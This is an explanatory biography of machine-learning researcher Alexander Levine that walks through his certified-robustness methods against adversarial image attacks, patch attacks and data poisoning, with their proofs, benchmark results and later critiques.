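# Alexander Levine: career and research on certified robustness

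## Education, positions and the problem of his doctorate

Alexander Levine is a machine learning researcher who works on robustness, which is how well a trained model performs when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. He received his PhD from the University of Maryland in 2023. There he and his adviser, Soheil Feizi, built classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) whose answers come with a proof that no tampering below a stated size can change them. He then spent about two years at the University of Texas at Austin as a postdoctoral fellow in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to choose actions that raise their total reward. In 2025 he joined a team at OpenAI that works on the oversight of AI models.

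### Degrees and posts

Levine earned a bachelor's degree from Brown University in 2016 and a master's from Maryland in 2020, according to the biography attached to his defense abstract, *Scalable Methods for Robust Machine Learning*. He was in the fourth year of his doctorate in May 2022 and the fifth in July 2023, so he probably started in autumn 2018. None of his published biographies includes that date or covers the two years after Brown.

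Levine (2022) presented his thesis proposal on 18 May 2022 to Feizi as chair, David Jacobs for the department, and Thomas Goldstein, who was also a coauthor. Levine (2023) defended the dissertation on 18 July 2023 before Feizi and four new members, Behtash Babadi as dean's representative, Furong Huang, Jia-Bin Huang and Abhinav Shrivastava. He completed the degree in August 2023, according to his website. Feizi came to Maryland from a postdoctoral post at Stanford and is an associate professor working on reliable and trustworthy AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi* page.

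Levine held his fellowship at the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning in Austin. His UT Austin staff profile, *Alexander Levine*, lists Amy Zhang in electrical and computer engineering and Peter Stone in computer science as his advisers.

The only evidence for Levine's move to OpenAI is an entry in UT Austin's *Students*, a list of Stone's past and present group members. The entry dates his fellowship from 2023 to 2025 and gives his next and current job as member of the technical staff on OpenAI's Safety Oversight team. A copy of the list from 13 March 2026 is the latest evidence of where he works. A copy of his own website from the day before still listed him as a postdoc in Austin. The UT Austin list is more credible, because people forget to update their websites when they change jobs and his former group is unlikely to have named so specific a team by mistake.

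OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, an advertisement for a senior post on that team, gives some idea of its work. The team builds monitor models to detect misuse and misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. It also does red-teaming, which means attacking its own safety systems to find weak points. The advertisement lists robustness among the team's research areas, which links the work to Levine's doctorate, but his own part in it is not public.

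The widely used computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Alexander Levine 0001* to distinguish him from another Alexander Levine, at Drexel University in Philadelphia.

### Adversarial attacks and certificates

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, often small change to a model's input that makes its output wrong. If a neural network classifies a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change too faint for a person to notice that makes the network misclassify it. As of 2019, the most successful practical defense was adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images during training and add them to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when an attack on a defended network fails, this doesn't show that other attacks would fail too. Stronger attacks later broke many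 defenses that had looked sound.

A certificate is a proven lower bound on how large a change to an input must be before the classifier's answer can change. Levine explains that an ordinary classifier assigns sample x to class c, while a certifiably robust one also returns a radius r and guarantees that no change to x smaller than r will change the classification. The guarantee covers only stability, so a wrong answer can still have a valid certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that are classified correctly with a certificate covering a stated size of attack.

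Such proofs are hard to get for large networks. By 2019, exact methods, which determine whether any harmful change exists within a given radius, had worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Conservative methods work on larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Even so, none of the conservative methods that analyze the network itself could handle one good enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

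### Randomized smoothing in 2019

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by classifying many randomly altered copies of an input and taking the most common answer, without analyzing the network. The base classifier, the ordinary model that classifies each copy, can be any network of any size. The standard version adds Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn from a bell curve of width σ, to each input value. This noise is much larger than the attacks in question and largely masks them.

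Two groups had already proved guarantees for this scheme, but loose ones, smaller than the true protection. Cohen and colleagues found the exact figure. Suppose the base classifier gives the leading class on a share p₁ of all noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p₂. Then the smoothed answer cannot change under any attack smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of the attack here is its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. With σ = 0.25, a leading class that wins 97.7 percent of the copies, and a runner-up that takes all the rest, the two terms are +2 and −2 and the radius is 0.5.

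The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who shifts the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the base classifiers that would give the leading class a share p₁ before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat plane as its boundary, at right angles to the shift. The leading class's share then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the shift, and it stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Every other base classifier with the same p₁ does at least as well, so the guarantee covers them all. Because the base classifier could be the flat-plane one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

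Levine made a small contribution to this theory. Cohen and colleagues credit a more general result, published after their own paper first circulated, to Salman and colleagues and to "Levine et al. (2019)". The second citation is almost certainly to Levine's earliest listed paper, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, with Sahil Singla and Feizi, since his other papers of that year have only two authors. For any function with values between 0 and 1, averaging over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function that can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Applied to the vote shares, this means that an attack of size ‖δ‖ can lower the leader's score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's score by at most the same amount, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by that rate gives the formula above, including the factor of one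 half.

On ImageNet, the method achieved 49 percent certified accuracy against attacks of L2 size 0.5, with a classifier that classified 67 percent of unaltered images correctly. An attack of size 1.0 could change one pixel across its full range of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify against larger attacks but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.0, the classifier classified only 44 percent of unaltered images correctly, and certified accuracy against attacks of size 3.0 was 12 percent.

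The method could not give the radius with certainty. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, because there are infinitely many possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues instead estimated it, using 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its share, with a 0.1 percent chance of error. At that rate, about ten certificates could be false over a test set of 10,000 images, with no way to tell which ones.

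Sampling is also slow. Each certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. Sampling limits the radius as well. Even if the base classifier gave the same answer on all n copies, one could conclude only that p₁ is at least α^(1/n), with an error chance of α. This bound approaches 1 so slowly that a radius of 4σ requires on the order of 100,000 copies even in this best case.

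The second gap was that Gaussian noise gives guarantees in L2 distance, but an attacker's changes need not be small by that measure. For example, a printed patch stuck on a road sign changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the rest untouched. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees against other kinds of attack, but they did not pursue the idea.

### The dissertation

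Levine tried to close both gaps. In Part I of his dissertation, he addresses the first by designing the random alterations so that a computer can check every altered copy instead of a sample. The vote shares are then exact, and the certificate is deterministic, meaning that it holds without any chance of error. Levine presents such methods for L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all input values), L0 distance (the number of pixels changed) and a family of measures between the two. To his knowledge, they were the first deterministic methods for these distances to work at the scale of ImageNet.

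Part II covers three other kinds of attack. A patch attack can change every pixel inside one small region of an image, while data poisoning adds, removes or alters training samples and leaves the input alone. The certificates for both are again deterministic. The third kind uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across an image to turn it into another, so a shift to the next pixel counts for less than a shift to the far corner. Levine's certificates for this kind still depend on sampling.

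Part III is about reinforcement learning and uses the word "robustness" more loosely. It deals with whether an agent can adapt to new goals after training, not with attacks. Levine borrows a technique from knowledge distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another, to help when the goals are complicated to describe. In the proposal a year earlier, he had named reinforcement learning as one of the settings to which he planned to extend robust learning methods, though he had not planned this version of the work.

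### What he has said about why it matters

Levine's main reason for working on the problem, which he gave in his 2022 proposal and repeated at his defense, was that adversarial attacks "represent a real security threat". The proposal says they are especially worrying where people use machine learning in safety-critical applications. At the defense he added that accuracy on test samples that resemble the training data can make a model look readier for real use than it is.

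In the proposal, Levine also argued that making a sampled certificate more trustworthy takes more computation, which he saw as a potential environmental and sustainability problem. He dropped this argument from the defense abstract. The concern is understandable given the run times above, which reach nearly two minutes per photograph. Exact certificates avoid this trade-off because they need a fixed amount of computation, and adding more would not make them more trustworthy.

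These are the reasons of a security researcher and an engineer. Levine has made no known public statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI, or AI governance, and has no known publication from his time at OpenAI. His taking a job on a safety team is some evidence of what he thinks is worth working on, but poor evidence of what he believes about the larger risks, because people with very different views on those risks do this kind of work.

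### Coauthors

As of October 2025, dblp listed 16 conference papers by Levine. Feizi is a coauthor on 15 of them, and the two men wrote seven of those with no other coauthors. These seven contain most of what the dissertation covers: the certificates for altered images, the defense against poisoned data and the work on goals in reinforcement learning. At least two of the seven got prominent slots at their conferences. An earlier copy of Levine's website lists an oral presentation at AAAI in 2020 for the paper on L0 attacks and a long talk at ICML in 2021 for the one on L1.

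Levine wrote the other eight papers with Feizi alongside colleagues in and around the group, and is not first author on any of them. Four are with Aounon Kumar, including a study of where randomized smoothing breaks down in high dimensions and a method for certifying reinforcement learning agents. Goldstein is a coauthor on three of those four. Wenxiao Wang led two papers on data poisoning. The remaining two, both with Rama Chellappa and Chun Pong Lau, are about defenses for image classifiers and for object detectors, which locate objects in an image.

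Levine's sixteenth conference paper, from 2025, is the only one without Feizi as a co-author. He wrote it with Stone and Zhang in Austin, and the three also wrote a 2024 journal article and a 2025 preprint together. Levine is first author on all three works.

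## Provable defenses against altered images

Levine and Feizi published their main defenses for images between November 2019 and March 2021. The first defense hides random pixels and relies on sampling. Their later defenses have deterministic certificates, first for attacks confined to a patch and then for any attack of limited L1 size.

### Randomized ablation

An L0 attack changes only a few pixels but can change them as much as the attacker likes, so it can easily overpower added noise. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed hiding most of the image instead of adding noise. Their method keeps k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a code that no real color uses. The base classifier, trained on images like this, labels many such copies, and each label counts as a vote.

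If an attacker changes r pixels, a copy that keeps none of them is the same before and after the attack, so the base classifier gives the same answer. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid every altered pixel. The chance that a copy keeps at least one altered pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The attack can change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so a class with a share above ½ + Δ always keeps its majority.

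Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With k = 45 and r = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the leading class needs about 88 percent of the votes. At this setting, the method correctly classified half of the test images with a certificate covering at least 8 pixels. Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate but raises Δ. With 100 pixels kept, accuracy rose from 96.7 to 98.8 percent, but the median certificate fell to 4 pixels.

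Lee and colleagues developed a similar defense at the same time. They replaced the discarded pixels with random values, so the base classifier could not distinguish them from real ones. Their median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for ablation. The ImageNet comparison understates the gap because Lee and colleagues counted each of a pixel's three color values separately.

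The defense reduced accuracy on unaltered images, especially photographs. In these 2019 tests, the defended classifier labeled 78.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0 percent for an ordinary network. On ImageNet the figures were 61.0 and 76.2 percent. The loss on MNIST was only about two percentage points.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their own MNIST classifier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defense. The classifier's true median protection is therefore between the certified 8 pixels and 31.

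The certificates still depended on sampling because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to check. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 5 percent chance of error in each certificate. They repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and a 0.1 percent chance of error, and the medians did not change.

### Counting every vote against a patch

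An ablation certificate for 25 pixels would cover a 5×5 patch, but it would also have to cover 25 pixels scattered anywhere, which is much harder. Because the pixels in a patch are all together, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, kept blocks of adjacent pixels instead of scattered ones. On an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four pixels kept at random have a 46 percent chance of including part of the patch, compared with 25 percent for a 2×2 block.

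Their best version keeps a vertical band s columns wide. The band can start at any column, wrapping around at the edge, so an image with w columns has only w possible bands, and the base classifier can classify all of them. A patch m columns wide touches at most m + s − 1 bands, wherever the attacker puts it.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns. With bands 4 wide and a patch 5 wide, the patch touches 8 bands and cannot affect the other 24. At worst, all 8 votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, and each switch narrows the lead by 2. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe. A vote of 25 to 7 can be certified, but at 24 to 8 an attacker might force a tie.

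Counting every band's vote takes 32 passes through the base classifier, compared with 10,000 or more for randomized ablation, and gives an exact certificate. Exactness alone raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. It also made abstaining useful. Sampled methods commonly treat every vote that the leading class doesn't win as a vote for a single rival, so abstaining gains nothing. With exact counts, a band with no useful information can abstain, as many bands in MNIST images should because they are entirely black. Letting bands abstain, or vote for several classes at once, raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22 to 53 percent.

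The main rival in 2020 was a defense by Chiang and colleagues that calculates the range of values each part of the network could take under attack. One of those colleagues, Thomas Goldstein, later served on Levine's thesis committee. Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi achieved 57.6 percent certified accuracy, compared with 30.3 percent for the older defense, and classified 83.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 47.8 percent. On MNIST, the older defense had the higher certified accuracy, 60.4 percent against 52.4 percent. Chiang and colleagues had written that their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi's method did scale to it, but certified only 13.9 percent of images against patches covering about 2 percent of the picture.

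The guarantee covers only patches. An attack that makes tiny changes all over the image reaches every band at once. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one. They warned that a proof of robustness could make users overconfident in a system's general reliability.

### Later patch defenses

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues objected that the method sacrificed too much accuracy and speed for what it guaranteed. It lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by about 30 points and made classification about two hundred times slower, since an image 224 columns wide needs 224 passes.

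They kept Levine's voting rule and changed the base classifier to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a set. It can skip the squares that are completely hidden, which saves most of the computation. It also copes better with a mostly hidden image, because each visible square can draw on all the others from the start. They saved more time by classifying only every tenth band. Some of the improvement came from a better choice of when to stop training, which let an ordinary network reach 18.3 percent certified accuracy.

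*PatchCleanser* (2021) takes the opposite approach and hides a small part of the image at a time. It slides a mask across the image in steps small enough that at least one position covers the whole patch. If the classifier gives the same answer at every position, the method returns that answer. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each masked image that gave a minority answer. If the first mask already covers the patch, the second should make no difference, so the method returns a minority answer that stays the same at every position of the second mask. It certifies an image if the classifier is right under every pair of masks.

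Masking leaves most of the image visible and works with any classifier. Its ImageNet scores, given in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), are well above those of the voting methods. The table compares results from 2020 and 2021 for patches covering 2 percent of the image. The times, and the scores for Levine's method, come from Salman and colleagues.

| Defense | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 images |
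|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet-50 network) | 76.1% | none | 0.67 s |
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 14.0% | 149.5 s |
| Salman and colleagues, every band | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| Salman and colleagues, every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |
| *PatchCleanser* | 83.9% | 62.1% | not in this comparison |

In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) objected that both kinds of defense require the patch size, which a real attacker would not reveal. This is a serious problem for masking, because a mask smaller than the patch cannot cover it. It matters less for Levine's method, because the classifier votes the same way whatever the patch size, and the size is needed only to calculate the certificate. With bands 4 columns wide, for example, a lead of 20 votes is safe against any patch up to 6 wide.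 Levine and Feizi also found that the best band width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained model could be used for many sizes. Very large patches defeat both approaches. Yang and colleagues put masking's certified accuracy at only 20.5 percent for patches covering a quarter of an ImageNet picture.

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 builds on masking. *CertMask* (2025) looks for the best set of masks to cover the possible patch positions, while *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to certify images that already carry a patch. Some of the highest scores come with weaker guarantees. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70.1 and 73.6 percent on ImageNet for 2 percent patches, depending on the network, but it certifies detection, so the system may raise an alarm instead of recovering the right answer. *Scalable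 and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right class stays among the classifier's top few answers, and did so for 29.9 to 57.3 percent of samples with patches 96 pixels wide.

These defenses are still far from routine use, as a test on traffic signs shows. Levine and Feizi had used stickers on stop signs as an example of the danger in 2020. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 and 4.8 percent of images with two ordinary networks, which misread signs once part of the image was hidden. Training the networks on masked images raised this to 53.5 and 60.0 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Levine had trained his base classifiers on partly hidden images from the start. The defense still takes a lot of computation,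 with 666 passes through the network for each test image, and the experiment used digital patches, not real stickers.

### Splitting noise

An attack of limited L1 size can change every pixel, so there may be no unchanged bands to count. The best certificates for such attacks in 2020 came from Greg Yang and colleagues, who added a random amount between −λ and λ to each color value. Their proof requires the noise in each value to be independent of the rest, which leaves far too many possible combinations to check.

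When noise is added to an image, the amount added to each value must be independent for the guarantee to hold. Suppose an image has only two values, and the same random amount is added to both. The noise then has no effect on a base classifier that votes yes when the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, because it cancels out. Changing the image from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an L1 distance of 0.4, switches every vote from yes to no. With λ = 0.5, the usual guarantee would allow at most 40 percent of the votes to change.

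In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) removed this requirement by splitting the range of each value instead of adding noise to it. Color values run from 0 to 1. For each one, the method picks a cut point uniformly at random between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half, and replaces the value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If the cut point is above 1, the range stays whole and the value becomes 0.5 regardless of the original.

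Now take two images whose i-th values differ by δᵢ. That value comes out differently in the two copies only if the cut falls between the originals, which has a chance of |δᵢ|/2λ. The chance that at least one value comes out differently is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(copies differ) ≤ |δ₁|/2λ + |δ₂|/2λ + … = ‖δ‖₁/2λ

where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 size of the attack. This step is called a union bound, and it holds however the cuts depend on each other. An attack can therefore change any class's vote share by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ. If the top two classes have shares p₁ and p₂, the answer is safe against every attack smaller than λ(p₁ − p₂).

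Because the cuts may depend on each other, one random number can determine them all. The developer fixes an offset for each color value before the classifier is used, and each cut is the shared number plus its offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, and it matters only which two levels a cut falls between, so there are 2λ × 255 cases. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, this comes to about 3,090 copies, and the computer checks them all. Without the offsets, about 92 percent of those copies would be plain gray.

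In the 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, the method had 36.5 percent certified accuracy against attacks of L1 size 4, which can change color values by a total of 1,020 brightness levels. Added noise had 27.1 percent. The method was slightly less accurate than added noise on unaltered images, at 55.0 percent compared with 57.5 percent. At the highest noise level, an exact certificate took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for a sampled one.

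On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images at three noise levels and reported better results than with added noise in every setting. They published these results as curves, without percentages. Exact counting contributed less to the improvement than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise. Cutting also makes the copies easier to read, because the base classifier has to learn to ignore only one uninformative value, 0.5, instead of the wide range that added noise can produce.

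### Two less common distances

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) produced the first certificate against Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness around an image. Their method adds noise to the flow of brightness between neighboring pixels, so that whatever one pixel loses, its neighbor gains. The smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals their Wasserstein distance, so an existing L1 certificate for the flows also applies to Wasserstein attacks. The median certificate on MNIST was 0.0132, equivalent to moving 1.3 percent of the image's brightness by one pixel, compared with 0.0062 for ordinary pixel noise. Both figures are tiny, but in practice the classifier withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than it could certify. Adversarial training worked better against large attacks. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023)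 later tried the method on time series and reported "limited success".

Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, extended splitting noise to distances that add up |δᵢ|ᵖ for some p between 0 and 1. These distances fall between L0 and L1. Changing a value completely adds the full amount to the distance, and a slight change adds less. The method cuts each value's range into pieces of random width, chosen so that the chance of separating two values that differ by δ follows |δ|ᵖ. With p = ⅓, it certified 20.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images against attacks that could completely change eight color values, while converting the older L1 certificates gave 6.1 percent. The practical value is doubtful, since Levine and Feizi acknowledged that nobody had yet used such attacks. The technique fails for p above 1, so exact certificates for L2 distance at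 ImageNet scale remained an open problem in 2022. At p = 0, it becomes an exact version of randomized ablation, with slightly smaller guarantees but much less computation. Levine and Feizi had already used a form of this version against poisoned training data.

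## Poisoned training data and the limits of randomized smoothing

The defenses described so far assume clean training data, but developers who collect millions of images from websites and users cannot check each one, which makes data poisoning possible. Levine and Feizi responded by applying the idea of randomized ablation to the training set. Each base classifier learns from a small part of the data, so a few poisoned samples affect only a few classifiers. Levine also worked with Wenxiao Wang on the limits of this approach, and with Aounon Kumar on the limits of what randomized smoothing can certify.

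### Deep Partition Aggregation

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number. They add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by k, and use the remainder to assign the image to a part. They train one base classifier on each part, and the k classifiers vote on every new input.

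The part a sample goes into depends only on the sample itself, so adding or deleting other samples never moves it. One insertion or deletion therefore affects one part and changes at most one vote, which narrows the lead by at most 2. Suppose 250 classifiers cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes, giving "cat" a lead of 90. An attacker who makes 45 changes could tie "cat" and "dog" at 105 votes each. The method breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower number, so the certificate covers 45 changes if that class is "cat", but only 44 if it is "dog".

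Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may have a different pixel sum and be assigned to another part, where it can corrupt a second classifier. A certificate for 45 changes therefore covers 45 new images but only 22 altered ones.

The proof also requires that training on an untouched part produce exactly the same classifier as before. Training a neural network normally depends on random numbers and on the order of the samples, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seed and sort each part before training.

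Randomized ablation would have picked each classifier's training samples at random, and estimating the vote shares reliably would have required a very large number of classifiers. That is practical when each vote is one pass through a network, but here each vote requires training a classifier. Dividing the training set into separate parts avoids the sampling and exposes at most slightly more classifiers to changed labels. With 60,000 training samples, 50 for each classifier and 200 changed labels, random selection would expose 15.4 percent of the classifiers to a changed label, while separate parts expose at most 16.7 percent.

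A second version of the method deals with attackers who change only labels. Because the images can still be trusted, every classifier can learn from all of them, but it uses only the labels in its own part. A shared network first learns visual features from the unlabeled images, so each classifier then needs few labels. The method sorts the images and assigns them to parts in turn, ignoring the labels, so a relabeled image stays in its part and counts as one change instead of two.

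The table gives results for MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. "Median certificate" is the number of changes that the method provably withstands on at least half of the test images.

| Training data and attack | Classifiers | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Average accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
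| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| MNIST, changed labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates, since a certificate can never exceed half the number of classifiers, but it leaves each classifier with less to learn from. On MNIST the larger certificates are worth the loss of data, because a vote among 3,000 classifiers that are each wrong half the time is still right on 93 percent of images. On CIFAR-10 they are not, because each classifier learns from only about 200 photographs with 250 parts, and with 1,000 parts the vote is wrong on more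 than half of the test images, so no median certificate exists. The best setting withstands only nine changes, or 0.02 percent of the training set, and gets 70.2 percent of images right. An ordinary network trained on all the data got 93.0 percent in Levine and Feizi's ablation tests.

To their knowledge, nobody had certified a classifier against general poisoning before. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already developed a certified defense against changed labels, which withstood 175 changes on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. It worked only with linear classifiers and classified fewer than 60 percent of clean MNIST images correctly. The large improvement on CIFAR-10 depends on the images being clean, because all the classifiers share features learned from them.

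### Finite Aggregation

In the follow-up, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the training sets overlap. They split the data into k × d small parts and train k × d classifiers, each on d of the parts. Each classifier still trains on 1/k of the data, but each sample is now used to train d classifiers.

One poisoned sample can corrupt d votes, but there are also d times as many votes, and the certificate can account for how the affected classifiers already vote. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 classifiers. Suppose that, of the 32 that share a certain part, 20 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes. If poison turns all 32 to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 2 for each of the 20, by 1 for each of the 4, and not at all for the 8. The total reduction is 44, compared with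 64 under the older certificate. To certify r changes, the method adds up the reductions from the r most damaging parts and checks that the lead is larger than their sum.

At these settings, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the method classified correctly and certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent. The largest gains elsewhere were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on a German benchmark of traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the new certificate was larger than the old one for 38 percent of images, by an average of 1.2 changes. The defender must train 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, each on as much data as before, and few developers would do 32 times as much training for an improvement of that size.

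Wang and colleagues also measured how pessimistic certified accuracy is. It is calculated as if the attacker could poison the training set differently for each test image, but a real attacker has to poison it once for all of them. On CIFAR-10, with 50 classifiers and a single change to the training set, certified accuracy was 67.9 percent, while the guaranteed accuracy against one attack on the whole test set was 68.8 percent.

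### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that the amount of poisoned data any defense can withstand depends on how much clean data the task requires. They conjectured that if the best training method needs n clean samples to classify an input correctly, no defense with N training samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that once more than one sample in n is poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain more than one poisoned sample on average.

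In its precise form, the conjecture concerns one input and its most likely label. Let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner gets that input right with at least a fixed probability. Under the conjecture, for any learner and any training set size N, an attacker can reduce the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and deletions. The attacker must know the distribution of the clean data. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat".

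Wang and colleagues analyzed three simplified tasks:

- Each of k classes has exactly one possible input, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which input. It needs on the order of k samples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defense.
- There are m unrelated inputs, so the label of one says nothing about the others and the learner can only memorize. It needs on the order of m samples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data is enough.
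- Each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Let Δ measure how much closer the input is to the center of its own cloud than to the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ samples, and poisoning about Δ/k of the data is enough.

For the clouds, the proof establishes only a minimum number of samples. If the true number is much larger than k/Δ, the conjecture predicts a smaller lethal dose than the proof establishes. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) names only the other two cases as rigorously proved.

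The same gap affects the general argument for the conjecture. Suppose a learner has to tell apart two data distributions, and the largest difference in probability they give any event is δ. The learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples, and an attacker can disguise one distribution as the other by changing a share δ of the data. These two facts fit the conjecture only when on the order of 1/δ samples are also enough.

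With noisy labels they are not enough, and a calculation suggests that the conjecture is then false. Suppose an input's correct label appears on 51 percent of its copies in the data and a wrong one on 49 percent. Finding the more common label with 90 percent reliability takes about 4,100 samples (n), so with a million samples (N), N/n is about 240. But the correct label leads by about 20,000, so a learner that counts labels can withstand nearly 20,000 insertions or deletions. A split of 50.1 to 49.9 makes the ratio between these two figures ten times larger, so no single constant can make the conjecture hold at all noise levels. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks such as recognizing digits, where nearly all labels are right.

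Where it does hold, partition methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided their classifiers use the most data-efficient learner available. If N training samples are split into parts of n, each just large enough for a classifier to be usually right, the vote withstands a number of changes equal to a fixed fraction of N/n. In the noisy example, by contrast, splitting the million samples into parts of 4,100 would withstand only about 100 changes.

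The practical advice is to look for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically varied copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the defender could use twice as many, which roughly doubled the certified number of changes. On traffic signs, that number more than tripled. These gains follow from the voting proof alone, so they support the advice but are not evidence that no defense can exceed the limit.

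A better test of the conjecture came from a rival defense that seemed to exceed the limit. Jia and colleagues' method classifies images by their nearest neighbors in the training set, and it withstood far more poisoning than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture was right, the method had to contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted one, which compares images by the directions of their edges, and used it for the base classifiers in Deep Partition Aggregation. Deep Partition Aggregation then did about as well as the rival method.

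The conjecture covers attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* argues that the conjecture overestimates how much attackers can lower overall accuracy, because the same poisoned samples may not be able to harm every test input at once.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023), working without Levine, tested Deep Partition Aggregation on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of classifiers grew. Training 16 classifiers took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, although classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14. Computing time is therefore a weaker objection than it had seemed, but the guarantee is still tiny, since 16 classifiers can certify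 at most eight changes among the 1.28 million images.

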